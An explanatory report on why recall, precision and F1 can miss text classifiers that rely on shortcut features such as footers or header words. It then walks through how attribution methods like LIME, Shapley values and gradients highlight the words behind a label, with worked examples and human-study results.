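# Using explanations to check what evidence a text classifier relies on, beyond recall, precision and F1

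## What do recall, precision and F1 leave out?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several fixed classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, positive or negative for a film review, and real or fake for a news article. To build most classifiers, developers collect texts that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels agree with most of the human ones. The resulting classifier can rely on anything in the texts that correlates with the labels, whether that is the wording a person would point to or a signature line, a date format or the name of a news agency.

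To estimate how a classifier will do on new texts, developers run it on labelled texts they kept out of training, called a held-out test set, and count the right and wrong labels. Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 summarise those counts. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, observed that researchers usually judge classifiers on scores of this kind alone. But two classifiers can match on every score and still rely on different things in the text, so it is also useful to check which words led to their labels.

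### From four counts to one score

In a task with two classes, one of them counts as the positive class, usually the one somebody wants to find. Every text in the test set then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive text that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive text that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a negative text that it flags by mistake, and a true negative (TN) is a negative text that it leaves alone. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix, and the common scores are short formulas on it:

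$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually positive, and recall is the share of positive texts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. When positive texts are rare, a classifier therefore can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 leaves out true negatives, so it can change a lot depending on which class counts as positive.

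Macro-F1 is meant to deal with that by treating each class in turn as the positive one and averaging the F1 scores. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank the same classifiers differently. In this report, macro-F1 means the average of the per-class F1 scores.

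In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) treats recall, precision and F1 as functions that take a confusion matrix and return a single number. Two classifiers with the same confusion matrix therefore get the same score on each metric.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, of which 200 are positive. Two classifiers each find 160 of the positive texts, miss 40 and raise 40 false alarms. Both classifiers have precision and recall of 160/200, or 0.80, so their F1 is also 0.80. Their accuracy is 0.92. On the negative class, both have precision and recall of 760/800, or 0.95, which makes their macro-F1 0.875.

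One classifier responds to the content of the texts. The other flags any text with a certain footer, which happens to appear in 160 of the positive texts and 40 of the negative ones. If their mistakes don't overlap, the two classifiers disagree on 160 of the 1,000 texts but still have identical recall, precision and F1.

Then the organisation that sends the texts changes its template and the footer disappears.

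| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier, before | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Footer classifier, before | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Content classifier, after | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Footer classifier, after | 0 | 200 | 0 | 800 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

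The footer classifier now flags nothing. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because the number of flagged texts, which precision divides by, is zero. Its accuracy is still 0.80 because 80% of the texts are negative.

### Why a random split cannot tell them apart

Developers normally make the held-out test set by randomly splitting one collection of labelled texts. If 80% of the positive texts in the collection carry the footer, roughly 80% of the positive texts in both the training and test sets will carry it. A rule that works in training because of the footer will therefore work on the test set too. A larger test set doesn't help, since it only measures the rule's success more precisely.

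*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Test images with the same arrangement can't show which rule the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, their network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

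Features like the position of the moons or the footer are shortcuts, which means they predict the label in the available data but aren't what the task is about. A person has to judge what the task is about. If the task were to find mail from one particular company, that company's footer would be good evidence.

The older and broader term is data leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 research fields. One example is a model that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. They declined to give a general list of illegitimate features, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes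 knowledge of the particular problem.

*Don't Push the Button!* (2024) distinguishes leakage caused by the split from leakage already in the data. If copies of the same text land in both the training set and the test set, a more careful split fixes the problem. The footer was already in the texts when they were collected, so every random split contains it.

Training may not favour the sensible rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that training runs differing only in their random starting point can produce models with equal held-out scores but quite different behaviour elsewhere. The held-out score alone gives no basis for choosing among them. In other cases, selecting for the highest F1 favours the wrong rule. A classifier that uses both the content and the footer would probably score higher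 than either classifier in the example, so a developer who selects for F1 would end up with one that relies partly on the footer.

### The newsgroup classifiers

The standard real example is now ten years old, and its classifiers are small and simple by present standards. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using part of 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of messages from online discussion groups. The classifier was a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes, and its input was the individual words in each post. It labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly.

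Ribeiro and colleagues then looked at which words had led the classifier to its label for a particular post. They included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so that word alone was enough to label them almost without error. Deleting the headers didn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier then picked up the names of frequent posters.

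They also trained the same kind of classifier on a cleaned version of the posts, from which they had removed many such features by hand. It got 88.6% of held-out posts right, so it looked worse than the original classifier. They also built an outside test set (labelled texts for the same task from a different source) of 819 web pages about each subject. On these pages, the classifier trained on cleaned posts did better, getting 69.0% right, while the original got 57.3%, not much better than chance.

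Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways besides headers, so the shortcut may not explain the whole fall from 94.0% to 57.3%. The cleaned classifier's score also fell, by almost 20 points. Comparing the two classifiers on the same web pages is more informative, because both had the same change of source. On those pages, removing the irrelevant words raised the score by nearly 12 points.

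These four figures are accuracies, not F1 scores. The argument carries over because F1 comes from the same kind of counts, and the counts don't record which words produced a label. In this case the arithmetic even fixes the order of the macro-F1 scores. On a test set with two equal classes, take a classifier with accuracy $a$ whose recall is $a+d$ on one class and $a-d$ on the other. Then

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{a-d^2}{1-d^2}$$

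which is never higher than $a$. The original classifier's macro-F1 on the web pages was therefore at most 0.573. The cleaned classifier's was at least 0.657, the value for the most lopsided pair of recalls that its accuracy allows. On the newsgroup posts, if one class makes up about 44% of the texts, as in the version of the collection that Nguyen used, the original must have scored above 0.93 and the cleaned one below 0.90. Anyone who chose between them by held-out macro-F1 would also have chosen the worse classifier.

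### The same failure in recent work

Larger models and newer collections haven't removed the problem. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which every real article comes from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject field reached an F1 of 1.000, because the two classes share no subject values. A simple classifier that used the text reached 0.9905, with 24 false positives and 44 false negatives in 7,766 articles.

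Verma then trained three classifiers on the whole collection and tested them on short political statements from a separate fact-checking dataset. None of them matched the accuracy of answering "real" every time. (The statements average 18 words and the articles over 400, so as Verma notes, the test changed length as well as source.)

Verma also found a reversal much like the one in the newsgroups. DistilBERT, a pretrained neural network, beat the simple classifier on a random split, with an F1 of 0.9993. When Verma trained the classifiers on articles with some subject labels and tested them on articles with others, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.259 and the simple classifier's to 0.807. Both fell partly because the share of fake articles changed, and after Verma corrected for that, the scores were 0.689 and 0.943. In the same experiment, DistilBERT's F1 on held-out texts from the training subjects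 was 0.9995, so a developer who checked that score before release would not have seen the problem.

The closest modern parallel to the footer is probably the line break. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that had learned to count line breaks. It scored 0.995 to 0.997 on some held-out sets, but 0.333 on all four outside sets where the two classes did not differ in formatting. With two equal classes, a program that gives every text the same label also gets a macro-F1 of 0.333. Evening out the formatting before training lowered the detector's average held-out score by 0.074 and raised its outside score.

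### Where the fault lies

The held-out score missed the problem because the test data lacked examples in which the shortcut led to the wrong label, not because the formulas are flawed. When Ribeiro and colleagues measured plain accuracy on the web pages, the problem was immediately visible.

Sometimes the held-out set already contains such texts. In the footer example, 40 positive texts lack the footer, and the footer classifier misses them all. 40 negative texts have the footer, and the classifier labels them all positive. A content classifier that ignores the footer should find about 32 of the 40 positives and label about 38 of the 40 negatives correctly. Recall and accuracy on these subgroups would therefore distinguish the two classifiers. Researchers already score toxic-comment classifiers by subgroup. D'Amour and colleagues recommend subgroup scores, tests on shifted data, and comparisons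 between versions of a text that differ in one chosen respect.

Someone has to know which texts to collect. For example, people compute recall on positive texts without a footer only if they already suspect the footer. The right subgroup can also be tiny or empty. In the news collection, the agency's name appears in 99.21% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, which leaves roughly 170 real articles without it and about nine fake articles with it, out of almost 45,000. The subject field separates real from fake articles without exception, so no subgroup of that collection could reveal a classifier's reliance on it.

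An outside test set also has to differ from the training data in the right way. Verma found that training on older articles and testing on newer ones barely reduced the classifiers' performance, presumably because each publisher's house style stayed the same over the period.

A drop in F1 on outside texts also doesn't show what caused it. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), one detector's F1 dropped from 96.94 to 67.23 (out of 100) when it moved to a second dataset. Part of that drop may come from a shortcut that stopped working, but detectors trained on the second dataset reached only about 80 on it, so that dataset is also harder. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports a more extreme case, an Urdu fake-news classifier whose F1 went from 0.929 to 0.005 on another dataset, where it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake. The 0.005 was calculated with "real" as the positive class,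 and the same predictions would score about 0.67 with "fake" as the positive class. Neither score shows which words or features were responsible.

### What looking at the words is meant to add

Seeing which words led to a label can give people a reason to suspect a problem that the scores miss. If "Posting" is among those words, it's fairly obvious which texts to collect next. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could usually tell from such words which newsgroup classifier was better, even though the worse one had higher held-out scores.

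Searching the training texts for words that go along with a label can show which patterns a classifier might use, but not which ones it does use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied a collection of sentence pairs in which the word "never" nearly triples the odds that the correct label is "contradiction". They tested ten surface patterns of this sort on two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on that collection. BERT depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, a difference that could not have been found by searching the training data they shared.

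Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between inspecting the words to decide whether to act on one label and inspecting them to decide whether to use a classifier at all. Nguyen gives an example of the first. A film review calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and says he can be hilarious, but warns that he isn't funny in this film. The classifier labelled the review positive, and "funniest" and "hilarious" were among the words that mattered most. A reader who sees those words can reject the label straight away. But they are reasonable words for a review classifier to use, and one such mistake is weak grounds for discarding the classifier.

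The footer classifier flags 200 texts, of which 160 are positive. If an explanation shows that it relied on the footer to flag one of those 160, a user who only wants the right answer on that text has little to complain about, but someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier should be alarmed.

Judging the whole classifier also requires looking at more than one text. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, point out that a nonsensical explanation can hint that a particular label is wrong, but finding out how often a classifier relies on nonsense requires checking many labels. To help people judge a whole classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing them a varied selection of texts that covers the most influential words. In the footer example, 800 of the 1,000 texts have no footer, and the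 classifier labels them negative because the footer is absent, which highlighting words in those texts cannot show. Someone who inspects ten texts at random has about a one in nine chance of never seeing the footer.

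## How are the words behind a classification found?

LIME, the algorithm that found "Posting" and "Host" in the newsgroup classifier, is one of several methods for producing highlighted words, the words an explanation presents as the reasons for a label. Most give each word an attribution score, which measures how much the word pushed the classifier towards or away from a label, and highlight the words with the largest scores. Some methods only need to run the classifier on new texts, so they work with any classifier. Others need access to its internal workings. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, call these two groups model-agnostic and model-dependent.

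For example, a spam filter reads a message that contains "refund" and "urgent", and no other word in the message affects its output. The filter labels a message spam when the probability it assigns to spam is above 0.5.

| Words left in the message | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| "refund" and "urgent" | 0.90 |
| Only one of the two | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Either word alone is enough for the spam label, and the second adds very little. Depending on the method, each word gets a score of 0.05, 0.40 or some other value.

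### Weights of a linear model

The easiest classifiers to explain are linear ones. A linear classifier multiplies a value for each word by a weight from training and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

The value $x_j$ can be 1 if word $j$ is in the text and 0 if it isn't, or it can be a tf-idf value, which is higher for words that are frequent in this text and rare in the collection. The product $w_j x_j$ is exactly what word $j$ contributes to the score. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used these products to explain a support vector machine in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, after dividing the constant $b$ equally among the words present.

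The spam filter can't be a model of this kind. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, converts its score to a probability with $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. To give a probability of 0.10 with neither word and 0.85 with one, its score must start at −2.20 and rise by 3.93 for each word. With both words the score would be 5.67 and the probability 0.997, not 0.90. The effect of "refund" in the filter depends on whether "urgent" is also there, and a single fixed weight can't represent that.

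### Removing words

Another option, the leave-one-out method, is to delete one word at a time, rerun the classifier and record how far the probability falls. This takes one extra run per word. Deleting "refund" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, so "refund" scores 0.05, and "urgent" gets the same score. Both words look unimportant because either one alone is enough to keep the probability high.

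Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, scored passages instead of words, to show lawyers which part of a document made it relevant to a case. They gave each passage two scores. The first is the fall in the document's score after deleting the passage, as a fraction of the original score, and the second is the classifier's score for the passage by itself. On these measures, "refund" gets 0.06 and 0.85, so it looks trivial on the first and decisive on the second.

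Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, looked for sets of words instead of scores. Their explanation is a set of words in the document such that deleting all of them changes the label, while deleting only some of them doesn't. Trying every combination takes too long for most documents (100 different words make 161,700 groups of three), so they used a guided search:

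1. Delete each word by itself and record any word whose deletion changes the label.
2. Among the deletions that didn't change the label, take the one that lowered the score most, and try adding each of the other words to it.
3. Keep extending whichever set has lowered the score most so far. Once a set changes the label, record it and ignore larger sets that contain it.

For the spam message, deleting "refund" or "urgent" alone leaves the probability at 0.85, still above the threshold. Deleting both lowers it to 0.10, so these two words are the smallest set whose removal changes the label. The first set this search finds is always one of the smallest possible for linear classifiers, but a smaller one may exist for other classifiers.

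Martens and Provost tried the search on web pages that a firm wanted to sort into adult and non-adult content, so that advertisers could avoid the adult ones. Allowing up to 30 words per set, they found an explanation for 84% of the pages they examined, and the smallest set averaged about 15 words. Finding a set took about three seconds for a linear classifier and almost three minutes for a nonlinear one, which was slower to run. The search failed when a page had so much evidence of adult content that deleting 30 words didn't change its label. Some of the sets exposed obvious mistakes. For example, deleting just "searches" and "airline" removed the "adult" label from one harmless page.

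### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also deletes words, but many at a time and at random. It then fits a small linear model that imitates the classifier on the altered texts:

1. Pick at random how many different words to delete, then pick the words, and delete every occurrence of each. Do this thousands of times (the standard software uses 5,000).
2. Run the classifier on each altered text and record the probability.
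3. Give more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that uses at most $K$ words, and show those words with their weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a minimisation problem. Let $x$ be the original text, $z$ an altered text, $f(z)$ the classifier's probability for it, and $z'$ a list of ones and zeros for which of the original words it still contains. LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that solves

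$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_g \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error of the imitation. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the altered text and the original grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly. $\Omega(g)$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, which enforces the limit. Finding the best $K$ words is too slow, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

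If each of the spam message's four versions is counted once, with equal weight, the fitted linear model has a constant of 0.275 and a score of 0.40 for each word. It then predicts a probability of 0.275 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.075 for the full message, which is impossible. With one word, it predicts 0.675, where the filter gives 0.85. The linear model fits poorly because a sum of two word scores can't describe a filter for which either word is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting the quality of the fit alongside the explanation, which would warn users in a case like this.

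Weighting changes the result a lot. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out the weights in the standard software, which depend only on the share of different words deleted. For a message made up of just "refund" and "urgent", the full text has a weight of 1, the text with one word about 0.50, and the empty text about 0.0003. With these weights and one copy of each version, each word's score falls to about 0.05. The linear model now fits the first three versions almost perfectly and predicts 0.80 for the empty one, where the filter gives 0.10. (LIME draws its versions at random and in unequal proportions, so its actual scores would differ.)

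A narrow neighbourhood gives a word roughly its leave-one-out score, while a wide one can give a score eight times as large. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their experiments, the score of the word "came" was negative at a small width and positive at the default. The default width isn't very local, since a text missing half its words still has half the weight of the original.

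They also show that, with enough altered texts, LIME's scores settle on fixed values, which for a linear classifier are close to the products $w_j x_j$. But the number of altered texts their proof requires grows very steeply with the number of different words, so I would give little weight to small differences between scores on a long text.

The limit $K$ can also hide relevant words. With $K=1$, LIME would show only one of the two words in the spam message, and the reader could not tell that the other works just as well.

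### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a text, the calculation starts with no words and adds them back one at a time, recording how much each one raises the probability. A word's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders.

The spam message has two orders. If "refund" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.85, an increase of 0.75. If it comes second, the increase is only 0.05. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.40, and "urgent" gets the same. For a text with a set $F$ of words, the general formula for word $i$ is

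$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They proved that among explanations that add up one score per word, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the scores plus a base value must equal the classifier's output, as they do here (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.90). Second, missing words must score zero. Third, if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, that word's score must not fall. Leave-one-out scores fail the first condition because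 they add up to only 0.10, while the outputs for the full and empty messages differ by 0.80.

The number of word subsets doubles with each extra word and passes a million at 20 words, so SHAP has to estimate. One of its methods, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. For a text with $M$ words, an altered version that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

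This weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the linear model has to match both exactly. In the example, the model starts from a constant of 0.10 and adds 0.40 for each word. It predicts 0.50 for a message with one word, where the true value is 0.85, because no additive model can fit all four versions of the message.

Users of Shapley values also have to decide what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare two common choices. One replaces the missing words with reference values, such as blanks. The other averages the classifier's output over realistic texts that contain the remaining words. If nearly every real message with "refund" also has "urgent", the second choice puts the value of "refund" alone near 0.90, because most of the texts it averages over still contain "urgent". The two choices give the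 same values only when words occur independently, which they rarely do in ordinary language.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

Neural networks turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes when those numbers change slightly. Software can compute it for all the words at once by working backwards through the network. Some methods use the squared gradient as a word's score. Others multiply the gradient by the embedding, which is called gradient times input. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for these methods, points out that deletion-style methods approach a gradient as the change to the text becomes extremely small.

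To try this on the spam message, suppose that each word can be partly present, with amounts $r$ for "refund" and $u$ for "urgent" between 0 and 1. The formula

$$p = 0.10 + 0.75r + 0.75u - 0.70ru$$

matches all four probabilities. With both words fully present, the slope for either one is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, the same as its leave-one-out score. The filter is already nearly certain at that point, so a slight change to one word barely matters.

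The integrated gradients method deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline, such as an empty text, to the actual text. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 0.75 to 0.05, so the average is 0.40. That equals the Shapley value here, although the two methods don't agree in general. The result depends on the baseline, and the points between the baseline and the actual text are blends of numbers that don't correspond to any text a person could write.

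Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the classifier's output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the score it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit receives 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Each word's final score is the sum of the scores assigned to the numbers in its embedding.

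Arras and colleagues used this method on a convolutional network, which scans a text for many short patterns and keeps only the strongest match for each. That match receives all the relevance for its pattern, so if "refund" matched a pattern slightly better than "urgent" did, "urgent" would get no relevance from that pattern. DeepLIFT is a similar method that passes back the difference between the actual output and the output for a reference input. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) used all-zero embeddings as the reference.

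### Attention weights

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain ready-made numbers that look like attribution scores. At each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a word by taking a weighted average of information from the words in the text. These attention weights are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp\left(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

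where $q$ is a vector for the position doing the reading, $k_t$ is a vector for word $t$, and $d$ is the vectors' length. For classification, people usually take the weights from a special position whose final representation determines the label.

Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so they can't show that a word counted against a label. They also leave out what the network does with the information after the attention step. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for several kinds of explanation on a one-layer transformer and shows that the explanations can differ a lot. In its example from a sentiment classifier, all the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only attention ranked "popular" highest. LIME and gradient times input were the only methods that showed any word counting against the label.

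Real transformers have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, so someone has to choose how to combine them. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes two options: averaging the weights in the last layer and multiplying the weights through all the layers. An attention score for the spam message can't be calculated from the four probabilities, because two filters could give the same output for every possible text and have quite different attention weights.

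### Why the methods disagree

A second filter needs both words. Its probability of spam is 0.90 for the full message and 0.10 if either word is missing.

| Method | Question it answers | Either word is enough | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | How far does the probability fall without this word? | 0.05 each | 0.80 each |
| Word by itself | What is the probability with only this word? | 0.85 each | 0.10 each |
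| Smallest label-changing set | Which deletions change the label? | both together | either one |
| Unweighted linear fit | What is the word's average effect over all versions? | 0.40 each | 0.40 each |
| Shapley values | What does the word add, averaged over all orders? | 0.40 each | 0.40 each |
| Gradient times input | How sensitive is the output at the full text? | 0.05 each | 0.80 each |
| Integrated gradients | How sensitive is it on the way from an empty text? | 0.40 each | 0.40 each |

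All of these statements about the filters are correct. Shapley values are the same for both filters, even though a spammer who dropped the word "urgent" would get past only one of them. Leaving one word out distinguishes the filters but makes both words look unimportant in the first. This is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because shortcuts often come in groups. For example, a classifier that lost the header word "Posting" would often still have "Host".

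Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually the wrong question, because every method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent and what to compare the text with. I mostly agree, but a method can still be wrong. LIME, for example, can inaccurately estimate what it is meant to measure if it uses too few altered texts. Researchers can also test whether the classifier actually used the words a method identifies.

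The methods often disagree. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares the top 20 word pieces from each of five methods on a transformer that sorts medical abstracts. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. (Two lists of 20 that share ten items score 10/30, or 0.33.) The methods agreed well on clear-cut categories and much less on ambiguous ones, where the classifier also made more mistakes and people would most want an explanation.

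To check a classifier, I would start with a method such as Shapley values, which gives credit to words that can substitute for each other. I would then delete the suspicious words together to see whether the label changes.

### From single texts to the whole classifier

The simplest summary of a whole classifier is a list of top words for each class. For a linear classifier, developers can sort the words by weight. For other classifiers, they can explain the predictions on many texts and combine the scores for each word.

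Arras and colleagues pooled word scores separately for a linear support vector machine and a convolutional network, both trained to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The two had almost the same accuracy, 80.10% and 80.19%, but their top 30 words for the space topic were quite different. The network's list had words like "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA", while the support vector machine's list included the names "henry", "pat" and "nicho". "Nicho" appeared in only nine training posts, all about space.

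Such lists can also mislead: "she" was on the support vector machine's list for medicine because one post used it 18 times. Lists short enough to read also leave out most of the words a classifier uses. In the web-page study, Martens and Provost had to list more than 2,000 of the highest-weighted words before the list included a label-changing set for even half the pages. Ranking words by how often they appeared in explanations of single pages worked better, but the explanations for 100 pages contained 810 different words.

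To choose their varied selection of texts, Ribeiro and colleagues first explain every candidate text and put the sizes of the scores in a table $W$, with one row per text and one column per word. The importance of word $j$ is the square root of its column total:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

A word that matters in many texts therefore counts for more, though not in direct proportion. A set of texts $V$ covers a word if the word has a nonzero score in at least one of them, and the coverage of the set is the total importance of the words it covers. The method repeatedly adds the text that increases coverage most, up to a limit of $B$ texts.

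Here is a made-up example with four messages:

| | refund | urgent | invoice | prize | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Message 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Message 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Column total | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Message 2 covers words worth 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0, more than any other message, so the method picks it first. After that, Message 1 would add nothing, even though its scores have the largest total. Message 3 would add 0.6 and Message 4 would add 0.5, so with a budget of two messages the method shows Messages 2 and 3. The user never sees "Tuesday", the one word here that looks like a shortcut, though a budget of three would have included it.

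Finding the best set is computationally hard, but choosing texts step by step always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage. This method should work well on common shortcuts. For the footer classifier, the footer would be by far the most important feature, so the first text selected would contain it. Most of the computation goes into explaining all the candidates beforehand. Explaining 1,000 messages with 5,000 altered texts each requires five million runs of the classifier.

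### What a list of words cannot show

Even an accurate list of words leaves out word order. Suppose a message reads "This is not urgent and I do not want a refund". A filter that ignores "not" could produce the same highlights as a filter that considers it but still classifies the message as spam. If "not" appears in the list with a negative score, the list doesn't show which word it modifies, and LIME deletes both copies of "not" at once. Highlighting phrases instead of single words helps. Some methods that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested select phrases of two to four words, so "not urgent" could appear as one item.

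Deleting words also tends to leave ungrammatical text, on which a classifier may behave oddly. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues mention LLiMe, a recent variant of LIME in which a language model writes the altered texts so that they still make sense.

Reliance on length is harder to show. If a classifier flags long messages, deleting any one word shortens the message by about the same amount, so every word gets roughly the same small score. The few words that LIME displays would be mostly arbitrary, and a user could easily invent a reason why they matter.

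Explanations that highlight words can miss formatting entirely. One detector of machine-written text, for example, had learned to count line breaks, but a tool that splits texts into words has no item for a line break and can't highlight one. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example with images. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches from the photograph will explain why, since the colour covers the whole image.

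Missing text, like the absent footer, is a problem for other kinds of explanation too. Martens and Provost found that their method was of little use when a classifier gave a page the default label because it found no evidence for the other one. A formula from Lundberg and Lee partly solves this for linear classifiers. It assumes that words occur independently and gives word $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where $w_j$ is the word's weight, $x_j$ is its value in the text and $E[x_j]$ is its average value. If the footer has a weight of 1 and appears in 200 of 1,000 texts, its score is 0.8 in a text that has it and −0.2 in a text that doesn't. The missing footer now has a score, but so does every other absent word with a nonzero weight and average, and the vocabulary in the web-page study had 73,730 words.

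## Can people spot a flawed classifier from its highlighted words?

Someone has to read the highlighted words and decide whether they are good reasons for a label. Crowd workers did this very well in one well-known experiment, but in later experiments with other classifiers and flaws, people often did little better than chance. The classifiers in all of these experiments are small and old by present standards, so the results are better evidence about people than about current software.

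### Choosing between the newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker compared the two newsgroup classifiers, the original that relied on header words and the one trained on cleaned posts. They saw six posts, each with the six words that mattered most to each classifier shown side by side. Then they picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world and wrote down why.

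The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers in each. The highlighted words came either from LIME or from a greedy search, which keeps deleting the most influential word until the label changes. The posts were either a random sample or a varied selection that covered the most influential words. In all four versions, workers usually found the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy search, and much better with the varied selection than with random posts.

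In a talk later that year, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the success rate as 89%, most likely for the best version (LIME with the varied selection). With 100 workers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Most workers wrote that they chose one classifier because it clearly used more meaningful words.

The experiment had no group that saw the same posts without highlighted words, so it doesn't show how much the highlights helped. They probably helped a lot, because people in an earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues looked through many classification mistakes on the same newsgroup data and didn't notice the data's serious problems.

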